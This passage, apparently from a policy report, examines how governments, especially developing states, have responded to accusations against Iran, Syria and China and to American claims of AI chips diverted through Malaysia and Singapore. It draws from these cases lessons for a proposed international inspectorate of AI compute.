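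The board voted on 12 June, and Israel began bombing Iran on the 13th. Israel must have planned the attack well before the vote, so the finding did not cause it. But governments that had worried since Iraq that their votes might later be used to justify military action now had a recent example of an attack soon after a vote.

### Who changed sides in 2026

The same 35 states sat on the board for the last three votes in the table, so rotation cannot explain why support rose from 19 votes to 21 and then to 23. The IAEA announced the board's membership in September 2025, for a term that ran until the end of the 2026 General Conference, according to its *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025). Press TV's *Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat* (2026) reports that the conference was choosing its General Committee around 15 September 2026, so the vote of 9 September fell within that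 term.

Russia, China and Niger voted against all three resolutions, and each time one member did not vote. Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks, diplomats say* (2026) reports that this was Venezuela in June 2026. It was presumably Venezuela the other times too, since it also had no vote in June 2025. If so, at least four states must have switched from abstaining to voting in favor.

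Diplomats gave reporters the vote totals for September 2026 but not a full list of how each country voted. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the UK government thanks 13 co-sponsors, including Argentina, Chile and Peru. Together, the proposers and co-sponsors account for 17 of the 23 votes in favour. Xinhua, China's state news agency, named five of the eight abstainers in *伊朗批评国际原子能机构理事会通过的伊核决议* (2026): Brazil, Egypt, India, South Africa and Thailand.

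The remaining nine states are Colombia, Georgia, Ghana, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Togo. Six of them must have voted yes in November 2025, and three must have abstained. Colombia, Georgia and Morocco had supported the finding in June 2025. Even if all three voted yes again, at least three of the other six must have done so too. Of those six, Ghana and Pakistan had abstained in June, and Jordan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Togo had not been on the board. Chile and Peru were also new members, so either might have abstained in November before co-sponsoring the September 2026 text.

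The same arithmetic gives a rough count for the Global South. Leaving out Russia, the board had 15 members from outside the Global South. If all 15 voted for all three resolutions, which seems likely, four developing states joined them in November 2025, six in June 2026 and eight in September 2026. Eight others abstained in September, and Niger voted against the resolution.

### Why support grew

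The American and Israeli strikes of June 2025 did not obviously change the voting at first, although the NAM had long held that any attack on peaceful nuclear facilities was a grave violation of international law. Support in November 2025 was 19 votes, the same as in June, and abstentions had risen by one. Niger replaced Burkina Faso as the only developing state to vote against. A clear shift began only in June 2026, more than three months into a second war, which Gulf News reported had broken out on 28 February.

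One explanation is that Iran exhausted the patience of governments that had wanted to give it time. In their joint statement, the four sponsors listed the times the board could have reported Iran to the Security Council but put it off, starting in June 2025, when it found Iran in non-compliance. They added that Iran had allowed no access to any nuclear facility in the latest reporting period. They argued that the IAEA's statute obliges the board to report a finding of non-compliance, so the resolution would only complete what the board had started. A government that cares about inspections and dislikes Western pressure can accept this argument comfortably, because it lets the government vote for the procedure without endorsing the war.

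Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the American and Israeli strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. A deputy foreign minister complained that Iran's enemies had bombed the sites, disrupted the inspections and then used the disruption as a pretext. This argument is fair for the bombed sites, but it is a weaker defense of Iran's refusal to account for its uranium on paper.

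The war is another possible explanation. Ynet reported that Iran was firing at countries in the region in June 2026, and in the week of the September vote Iran struck American targets in Jordan. Jordan and Saudi Arabia are among the nine states whose votes are unknown. If they switched from abstaining to voting in favor, concern for their own safety is a more likely reason than anything in an inspector's report.

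Voting for the resolution had also come to have fewer practical consequences. In June 2025 a finding might still have helped to bring back UN sanctions. By September 2026 those sanctions had been in force again for about a year, and nobody expected Russia and China to let the Security Council add more, as Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains. This would explain why the resolution with the gravest formal consequence of the three won the most votes. Domestic politics may also have played a part, as Chile replaced a left-wing president with a right-wing one in March 2026.

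The Iranian attacks and the low risk of voting fit the timing best, since Iran had already kept inspectors away from the bombed sites for five months when support did not grow in November 2025. This inference rests on three totals and an incomplete list of names, and a single leaked tally could overturn it. The rise from 19 votes to 23 does not prove that developing states defer to inspectors once an accused state shuts them out.

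Brazil, Egypt, India, South Africa and Thailand abstained on the resolutions against Iran in both June 2025 and September 2026. Between the two votes, Iran lost track of its uranium or hid it, barred inspectors from the bombed sites and fired on its neighbours. Neither this conduct nor the attacks on Iran changed the five states' votes. Four of them belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also includes China and Iran, so they had a diplomatic reason to avoid condemning a fellow member. They would have the same reason if the accused state were China, which is also a much bigger trading partner for them than Iran.

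Six days after the September vote, Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, reported that the IAEA's General Conference had elected Iran to its General Committee despite an American attempt to block it. The seat is minor because the committee deals with procedure, but the election suggests that many governments treat a finding of non-compliance as a matter for the inspectors to pursue, not as a reason to shun the state concerned.

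### Syria and the late tip

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar, in Syria's Dair Alzour province, on 6 September 2007. Neither Israel nor the United States had told the IAEA about it beforehand. In April 2008, American officials published photographs of what they said was a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help.

Inspectors visited the site once, that June. Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building, but the inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli bombs, and then refused to let the inspectors return. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

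On 9 June 2011 the board voted 17 to six, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. That is less support than any resolution on Iran has received. Yet in both cases a foreign government supplied the intelligence, inspectors found uranium that the accused state could not explain, and that state stopped cooperating.

A vote on Iran five months later makes it hard to believe that developing states were punishing Washington for relying on spies. The agency's report of November 2011 relied on foreign intelligence more heavily than almost anything else it has published, yet the board passed a resolution expressing concern by 32 votes to two, with one abstention. That was 15 more votes in favor than the Syria resolution received, and the wording of the two texts explains more of the difference than changes in the board's membership do. Russia and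 China had agreed to the Iran text in advance, and it did not send the case to the Security Council. The Syria text sent that case to the Council while NATO was bombing Libya under a Council resolution that several developing states thought NATO had stretched.

In its September 2012 statement on Syria, the NAM condemned the Israeli attack and recalled the director general's complaint that the use of force and the "late provision of information by some Member States" had severely hampered the agency. It regretted that the board had never said so clearly. The movement was, in effect, complaining that the tip had come too late for inspectors to see the building.

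## What has happened when the accused was China?

No arms-control body has ever voted on a finding that China broke an agreement, so there is no record for China comparable to the 14 votes on Iran. But the United States has accused China of secret breaches several times, and two of those accusations, about a cargo ship in 1993 and a nuclear test in 2020, are quite similar to a tip about hidden chips. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 involved both American intelligence and an international inquiry that needed Chinese data. The UN Human Rights Council's 2022 vote on Xinjiang had little to do with American intelligence, but it is the only one of these four cases in which developing states had to vote on China in public.

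### The Yinhe

In the summer of 1993 American intelligence agencies believed that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking two ingredients of poison gas, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, to Iran. John Tkacik, then the lead China analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, recalled in an oral history drafted by van Heijst that he and his colleagues thought the information was "solid gold", and it went straight to the White House.

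The CIA worried that the Chinese would get rid of the evidence if Washington told Beijing about the shipment, so American diplomats waited until the ship had left Chinese ports before they raised it. Customs officers in Singapore boarded the ship and found the container on its manifest, but the crew had packed the containers so tightly that nobody could open the suspect container's doors. The manifest confirmed that a container was going to Iran, but not what was inside.

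China made the dispute public in early August and denied the accusation. The Los Angeles Times' *No Weapons Chemicals Found on Gulf Ship, China Says* describes how American warships followed the Yinhe for weeks and several Gulf ports became reluctant to let it dock. Saudi Arabia then offered to act as a neutral third party. Chinese and Saudi officials searched the ship in the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts present. They found toys and ballpoint pens in the suspect container and no chemicals in the other containers, about 600 in all.

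The State Department admitted this in early September and called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. Some officials insisted privately that the chemicals had been on board and that the crew had unloaded or dumped them on the way. One said, "I don't give a good goddamn whether it was on the ship or not." He cared instead that other countries saw Washington act.

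Beijing demanded a public apology and $13 million for the search of the Yinhe. It also used the incident to dispute a separate American claim that China had sold missile parts to Pakistan, over which Washington had just imposed sanctions (Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*). Tkacik said that Chinese officials brought up the Yinhe from then on whenever Americans said they had intelligence. He did not think China was innocent in general, and described plenty of evidence that it was selling weapons to Iran. A false tip can therefore help a government dismiss later tips that are true.

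Singapore and Saudi Arabia both helped to check the American claim. Saudi Arabia's result counted for more because the country was a close partner of the United States and had no wish to embarrass it. The Gulf ports that turned the ship away mostly wanted to stay out of the quarrel. This was about the easiest kind of accusation against China for these governments to handle, because a search of the ship could settle it and nobody asked them to vote.

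Even so, the search did not persuade the accusers. Their explanation was convenient, but nobody could rule it out because the ship had been at sea for weeks. If inspectors found an empty building at the inland site, American officials would probably say that China had moved the 20,000 chips by lorry, and they might be right.

### The alleged test at Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled the explosion and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (US Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). The State Department had voiced concerns about Lop Nur, China's old test site, since 2019. But according to *U.S.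 Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time Washington directly accused China of violating its obligations under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

The timing made the claim easy to attack. In October 2025 Trump had said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno cited the Chinese test as part of the reason. A Chinese spokesman called the claim a pretext for American tests. On 25 February another spokesperson said that the accusation was "entirely groundless" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026)).

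The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), a neutral technical body in Vienna, could examine this claim because it runs more than 300 stations that monitor for nuclear explosions. Its head, Robert Floyd, said on the day of the accusation that the stations had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February, after more questions, CTBTO (2026) added that they had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC on the day of the alleged test. The coordinates it gave are roughly 60 kilometres apart, though locations for such faint signals are imprecise.

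The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, which is 2 to 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs. The two events were far below that level, and the CTBTO said it could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

Seismologists can sometimes tell an explosion from an earthquake by comparing two kinds of wave. An explosion pushes outward and produces strong compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, produces relatively more shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. The American case rested on a magnitude 2.75 signal that a station in Kazakhstan recorded from about 720 kilometres away. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, also found the signal and agreed that its compressional waves were strong, but added that an earthquake can look similar when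 the best record comes from a single station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

The alleged muffling makes the signal still harder to interpret, because a well-hidden test and a small earthquake would both produce a faint one. A state can muffle a test by setting off the bomb inside a large underground cavity, which passes less of the shock into the rock. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang cites, estimated that this method, called decoupling, can reduce a test's apparent yield by a factor of up to 70 in salt and 20 to 40 in rock. NORSAR's head of seismology, Ben Dando, told Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, that a nuclear test of this magnitude would normally have a yield of perhaps tens of tons, but that a cavity could hide a yield of hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

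Satellite images did not settle whether the test took place. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the northern tunnels from three months before the alleged test and three days after it. They saw no significant change, but the site is large and the test could have taken place elsewhere. Christopher Yeaw, the American official who presented the seismic evidence, would not tell NPR whether Washington had any other intelligence.

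The treaty provides other ways to settle such a dispute. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, reminded the Conference that the monitoring stations were never meant to work alone. States could also ask each other for clarification, take confidence-building measures and request on-site inspections, for which the treaty would let them use their own national technical means. None of this is formally available until the treaty enters into force, which still requires ratification by nine states, including the United States and China. Inspectors would in any case be looking for traces of an event more than five years old, the kind of delay the NAM had complained about in Syria.

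Yeaw said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada (Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026)). China has also restricted the flow of data from monitoring stations on its territory, according to Ashtakala's *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026).

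### What developing states said about Lop Nur

Developing states said almost nothing in public. At the CTBTO they speak jointly as the Group of 77 and China. In March 2026, a month after the accusation, the group gave the organisation's verification working group a four-page statement on station maintenance, budgets, training and the measurement of noble gases (G-77 and China, 2026). It did not mention Lop Nur, and neither did the group's August statement (G-77 and China, 2026).

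In between, Indonesia's ambassador expressed serious concern about "any possible planning and preparation for nuclear test explosions" in the *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). He named no country, and the phrase fits Trump's announcement at least as well as the preparations DiNanno alleged in China.

These statements are poor evidence of what officials in Jakarta or Brasília believed, because China takes part in the group's statements and would hardly have agreed to one that accused it. But the group also did not condemn the American accusation, which it could have done without naming the United States.

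The NAM, where China is only an observer, was no more willing to take up the American claim. Before the spring 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) judged the movement "certain not to criticize China based on US claims". The movement's working paper expressed deep concern about recent "pronouncements and preparations" that suggested testing might resume, and condemned any move in that direction. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira read this language as aimed at the United States. They also note that members had been reluctant to criticise Russia for withdrawing its ratification of the test-ban treaty. Russia did so openly, so the movement's reluctance to name a nuclear power extends beyond China and does not depend on doubts about intelligence.

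Iran appears to be the only developing state that addressed the accusation publicly. On 9 March its delegation in Vienna complained of "unsubstantiated accusations against other States" by "a certain major power" (Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, *Iran Statement at 66th Working Group B of CTBTO*, 2026). The United States and Israel had attacked Iran nine days earlier, so its complaint is weak evidence of what other developing states thought.

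China's declared position on testing also helped it. Ashtakala points out that China supports the test-ban treaty's entry into force, calls on the nuclear powers to keep their moratorium and opposes new low-yield weapons, all of which the NAM wants too. She argues that this makes it hard to challenge China without appearing to oppose disarmament. The United States had cast the only vote against a resolution on the treaty in a UN General Assembly committee in 2025, so it was asking other governments to object to the breach of a ban that it no longer wanted to bring into force. An AI inspectorate would avoid this problem if Washington had joined the agreement and still supported it.

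Despite American objections, states at the review conference defended the neutral body by insisting on draft language that supported the test-ban treaty and its monitoring system and opposed a resumption of testing by any state (Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*). The conference ended without an agreed text because of the dispute between the United States and Iran.

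Fear of Beijing may explain some of the silence, but a government following only the evidence would also have kept quiet, because the CTBTO and NORSAR had both said they could not tell what had happened. By September 2026 American officials were raising their doubts with China in confidential talks, the Wall Street Journal reported (Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026)). At the end of that month the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026)).

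### The vote on Xinjiang

In 2022 the UN's human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang might constitute crimes against humanity. Western governments asked the 47-member Human Rights Council to debate the subject. The Jerusalem Post noted that their text did not condemn China, and the governments hoped that such a modest request would pass (Daily Sabah's *UN human rights body rejects Xinjiang debate after Chinese lobbying*).

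On 6 October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against holding a debate on abuses in Xinjiang. This was only the second time in the Council's 16 years that a motion had failed, according to Axios' *UN Human Rights Council rejects debate on Xinjiang abuses* (2022). Ukraine abstained but later said it supported the debate, so Human Rights Watch (2022) gives the vote as 19 to 18.

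FIDH's *UN Human Rights Council voted against debate on human rights violations* (2022) names the states that voted against the debate, and Human Rights Voices' *U.N. Human Rights Council Draft Decision* names those in favour. Each region has a fixed number of seats, so subtracting these votes from a region's seats gives its number of abstentions.

| Region | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
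| Africa | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Asia-Pacific | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Western Europe and others | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 19 | 11 |

Apart from China itself, 18 developing states voted against the debate, nine abstained, and four voted for it: Honduras, the Marshall Islands, Paraguay and Somalia. The first three had diplomatic relations with Taiwan at the time, and therefore none with Beijing, so they had less to lose than almost any other voting state. Several states with large Muslim majorities, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar and Senegal, voted with China even though the people concerned were Muslims.

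Four months earlier, no developing state had opposed the IAEA board's resolution on Iran. Pakistan, which abstained then, voted against holding the debate on China, and Brazil went from presumably supporting the Iran resolution to abstaining. The increase in "no" votes is the worrying change for an AI inspectorate. The Human Rights Council motion received more votes against than for, so the abstentions helped China, and the motion would have passed if three of the abstainers had voted yes.

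The Human Rights Council's vote on Xinjiang is a weaker guide to a vote on AI chips than the IAEA's votes are. The Council was voting on whether to debate the UN office's report, so a government could accept the report's findings and still vote against the debate. Many developing states dislike debates about any single country's human rights, partly because they might be the next subject. Few of them would have reason to fear an inspection for 20,000 undeclared AI chips, because they do not own that many. China also had not signed an agreement that let UN investigators search Xinjiang on demand, whereas an AI inspectorate would be checking promises that China had made to the other members.

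The evidence against China in this case came from a UN office, so governments could support a debate without trusting the CIA. Most developing states still declined to support one, after what GMA News' *UN Human Rights Council rejects holding Xinjiang debate* called intense lobbying by Beijing.

By October 2026, the international effort over Xinjiang had largely dissipated, according to ChinaFile's *The Global Cost of Ignoring Xinjiang* (2026).

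### The origin of COVID-19

American intelligence agencies have never agreed on how the COVID-19 pandemic began. In 2023 the National Intelligence Council and four other agencies thought the first human infection most likely came from an animal. The Department of Energy and the FBI thought a laboratory incident was more likely, and the CIA and another agency could not decide. None thought China had developed the virus as a weapon, and they had found no direct evidence of a laboratory accident in Wuhan.

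The World Health Organization (WHO) had started its own inquiry. In May 2020 its member states adopted by consensus a resolution asking it to identify the source of the virus. The text did not accuse China, so developing states could support it easily. Early in 2021 international experts travelled to China for a joint study with Chinese scientists. When they reported in March, the United States and 13 other governments, none of them developing states, complained in a joint statement that the experts had arrived late and had not seen complete data.

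WHO then set up SAGO, an advisory group of 27 scientists. In WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (June 2025), the group concluded that most of the available scientific evidence supports natural spread from animals to people. It lacked the information to investigate a laboratory accident, so it could neither rule one out nor establish that one had happened.

China held much of the missing information. WHO (2025) reported that China had not shared the material it had requested, which included hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and records of research and safety in the city's laboratories. In an April 2025 white paper, China said the work of tracing the virus within its borders was finished. SAGO, WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, disagreed.

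SAGO did not get the American evidence either. WHO asked for the data behind the US government's reports, but its head said WHO had received no access (CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*). SAGO's scientists could read only the published versions and found no new or conclusive evidence in the two from the intelligence agencies. An inspectorate that received an American conclusion without the material behind it could do little more than summarise the conclusion and set it aside, as SAGO did.

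Of the 23 scientists who signed the report, which described what China had withheld, 14 worked in developing countries, including Cuba, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Some were government officials, such as an assistant deputy minister in Saudi Arabia's health ministry. The members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked WHO not to list them as authors. Carlos Morel, a Brazilian scientist, resigned two weeks before publication and also asked to be left off.

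The signatories acted as individual experts, and their governments did not have to endorse the result. Still, scientists from Cuba and Indonesia signed less than three years after both countries had voted with China over Xinjiang. This is modest evidence that experts from developing states will report awkward facts about China when the question is technical and nobody counts their signature as a diplomatic vote.

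The inquiry remains open, and China has faced no formal penalty for withholding data. WHO could ask for the records but could not treat a refusal as a breach. Iran, by contrast, had a legal duty to account for its uranium, so its refusal became a reason to vote against it.

### How China differs from Iran

The inspectors in Iran found uranium that the government could not explain. No neutral body has reported such strong evidence against China in a dispute that began with American intelligence. The search of the Yinhe cleared the ship, the seismic data from Lop Nur were inconclusive, and SAGO leaned towards a non-laboratory explanation. Developing states may have been reluctant to offend Beijing in these cases, but they also had good reasons to doubt Washington. If inspectors reported that they had counted 20,000 undeclared chips, most of those reasons for doubt would no longer apply.

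China would still have far more ways than Iran to punish a government for its vote. It lends to many developing states and buys their exports, and researchers have tried to measure how much its finance influences their votes. Its veto in the Security Council might reassure a nervous government, which would know that its vote could not lead to UN sanctions or a war authorized by the Council. But China could retaliate without the Council, by delaying a loan or claiming to find a problem with a shipment of beef, and the government would have trouble proving that its vote was the reason.

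Governments can usually avoid that risk by making sure they aren't asked to vote. The Yinhe ended with a search, the Lop Nur accusation went into private talks, and the COVID-19 inquiry reported to WHO's director general. Western diplomats have also learned from the Xinjiang vote that they can lose, so they are unlikely to propose a resolution on China without counting the votes first. A governing board that had to decide on every finding would remove this option, although its members could still abstain.

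## How have governments answered American claims about chips diverted to China?

Since early 2025, American officials have publicly expressed concern that restricted AI chips are reaching China through Southeast Asia. The governments concerned have had to respond, and their responses are the closest available test of how third countries would receive a tip about hidden chips. Malaysia and Singapore opened their own inquiries and cooperated with American officials, and Malaysia also wrote new rules. Neither has said whether China got the chips. Both have asked the United States for information, and Singapore has publicly complained about how little it received.

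American claims about diverted chips are only loosely comparable to tips sent to an AI inspectorate. American export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies. A firm that declares one buyer and delivers to another, which officials call diversion, may break American law, but China never promised to observe that law. The accused are mostly companies, and no board of states has to vote on the claims. Some silence about China is therefore to be expected.

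### Malaysia's answers in 2025

The first claim Malaysia had to answer came from neighbouring Singapore, whose law minister, K Shanmugam, said on 3 March 2025 that servers in a fraud case had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reported that nobody knew for certain whether the servers had stayed there. Malaysia's trade ministry announced an investigation the same day. The investigation, which included American participants, had barely begun when the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, told parliament three days later that there were no findings or reports to show that the transfer had happened (Bernama, *No Finding, Report On Malaysia's Link In Nvidia Chip Fraud Case*).

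Later that month Zafrul said the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. American officials wanted to be sure the servers did not "suddenly move to another ship", Fortune reported. Zafrul had set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules on data centres.

In April 2025 Malaysian police opened an inquiry into the American allegations under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). Customs, the tax authority, the central bank and the communications regulator took part. Investigators wanted to know whether smugglers were using Malaysia as a transit point or working through local front companies. After 19 months the home minister said only that the inquiry was very complex and that the police had told the trade ministry about their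 progress.

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. This claim did not involve smuggled chips. The country's trade ministry replied that it was "verifying" whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). It said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under that law, and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions. It also offered to help any government monitor goods covered by that government's export controls.

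An AI inspectorate would have to deal with cases in which a Chinese company breaks an agreement through a secret training run abroad, with no undeclared chips in China. Much of the evidence would then be in a country such as Malaysia, which might also sit on the inspectorate's governing board. Its government would be both providing evidence and helping to judge the case, while having its own data centre industry to protect.

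Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered the June reports by saying that Beijing required Chinese companies to follow local laws and opposed "any act of coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China". He aimed the complaint at Washington and offered to work with Malaysia to keep trade open. Malaysia can therefore punish a Chinese company under Malaysian law without contradicting Beijing's stated position, but if it acts on an American blacklist, Beijing can call that coercion.

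In July 2025 Malaysia announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips would need a permit and would have to notify the government at least 30 days beforehand (Lim, 2025, *Malaysia's AI darling NationGate sees shares tumble after it got raided*). This put part of an American restriction into Malaysian law, giving Malaysia more rules of its own to enforce.

Malaysia's new permit rule applied only to chips leaving the country. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, explained that Malaysia still required no licence to import chips and did not make data centres disclose their customers. Smugglers would not apply for export permits, and without a record of imports, officials would struggle to notice that chips were missing.

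### Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed

Singapore's police and customs began investigating several server buyers in February 2025. Shanmugam said that an anonymous tip had prompted the investigation and that no foreign government had asked for it. The suspected crime was lying to suppliers about who would use the servers, which is fraud in Singapore regardless of American export rules on China. Prosecutors charged three men that month over transactions worth about $390 million, and by July 2026 they had charged four people and four companies in all. The offences carry up to 20 years in prison.

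Singapore police were also investigating Megaspeed, a cloud computing firm that reportedly bought Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars. The US Commerce Department had opened its own investigation of the company in 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). Singapore learned of the American interest only on 24 June 2025, when Commerce officials came to check Megaspeed's goods and documents, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

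The two governments had been investigating the same company separately for about four months. In March, Singapore had asked the United States for help finding out where the servers in its fraud case had gone. Singapore clearly allowed the June visit, though Washington calls it an enforcement action and Singapore calls it a voluntary check.

The police wanted to know whether somebody had sent the servers on from Malaysia to another country, contrary to what the companies had declared. They could not tell from the declarations alone, so they needed records from the countries at either end of the journey. In July 2025 they asked the American authorities for help in getting cooperation from Super Micro, an American company that supplied servers. From September they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. The ministry said the police had received "limited information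 or assistance".

In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role in the company, returned her passport and barred her from coming back.

Less than three weeks later, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a Super Micro co-founder and two other people. It accused them of routing servers worth about $2.5 billion to China through a Southeast Asian front company (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). By mid-November, prosecutors had not charged Super Micro itself.

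Prosecutors preparing an arrest have good reason to keep their evidence secret, and the two cases may not have involved the same servers. Still, an investigator in Singapore could reasonably suspect that Washington knew a good deal about Super Micro and chose not to share it. A tip to an inspectorate could likewise fail if Washington withheld evidence, and the accused state would then say it had been cleared.

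American officials also suspect Alice Huang of having worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. When the suspicion became public in November 2026, a slow investigation became a political crisis in Washington. Singapore has not endorsed or rejected the spying claim. Its home affairs ministry said only that the police had not investigated her for espionage.

### Did the chips pass through Malaysia?

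On 10 November 2026 Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry said that visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine and did not clear the company. The ministry was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the same day that there had been no indication of Megaspeed moving chips out through Malaysia. He added that he had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States, but that "we will, of course, collaborate".

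These denials are weak evidence about the chips, because Malaysia did not know who had imported them and was unlikely to notice where they went. Johari's remark also seems to conflict with the police inquiry, which was by then 19 months old. The two may be compatible, since the police were investigating smuggling through Malaysia in general and perhaps not Speedmatrix.

Jensen Huang testified under oath to a US Senate committee in early December that Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres and found nothing to support the claims of diversion, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026). When senators pressed him, he said that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let the staff look at some boxes of chips it had yet to install. Nvidia's general counsel then stopped shipments to the company. Huang also conceded that smugglers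 were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

An inspectorate could do little with this testimony. Nvidia had sold the chips and had a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong. Its staff also could not examine some of the boxes, so the matter is about as unresolved as the Yinhe dispute was in 1993 before the Saudi search, when the ship's container was still unopened.

American prosecutors can offer better evidence than this, because a sceptical foreign government can examine evidence presented at trial without having to trust the CIA. The Justice Department says it has charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. But trials are slow, and a smuggler's conviction would not show that the Chinese government knew about the smuggling.

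### The new American rules

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which it said "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rules were meant to curb China's access to chips through overseas data centres, according to Tham's *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026). A week later the department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need additional licences and are unlikely to get them. Washington could take these steps without any of the five governments agreeing that chips had gone to China.

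Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help with American checks on companies in his country. He also explained why sales figures make Singapore look worse than it is. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, because most went straight from the factory or port to buyers elsewhere. An inspectorate that tried to track chips through sales records would have the same problem.

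The prime minister was blunter on 24 November, according to *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026). "We do not enforce America's export controls," he said, though he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around them. He proposed sharing information so that America could do its own enforcement. He also said that Singapore had requested information and "not all of it was forthcoming."

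Malaysia asked the American embassy and trade officials to clarify what the AI chip restrictions required, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). It also said it would review past shipments under its own law, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

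By 1 December Malaysia had gone further, telling the operators of all 117 approved data centre projects not to host the seven blacklisted companies, lease capacity to them or do any other business with them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). It did this because the companies were on an American list, before its own police had announced any conclusion. This is the closest either government has come to accepting an American accusation on trust.

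### "Give us a list"

On the same day, Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the American rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", so he had proposed that Washington "give us a list". The News International explained that officials could use the names to track shipments in a public registry and check that nobody had secretly sent the chips elsewhere.

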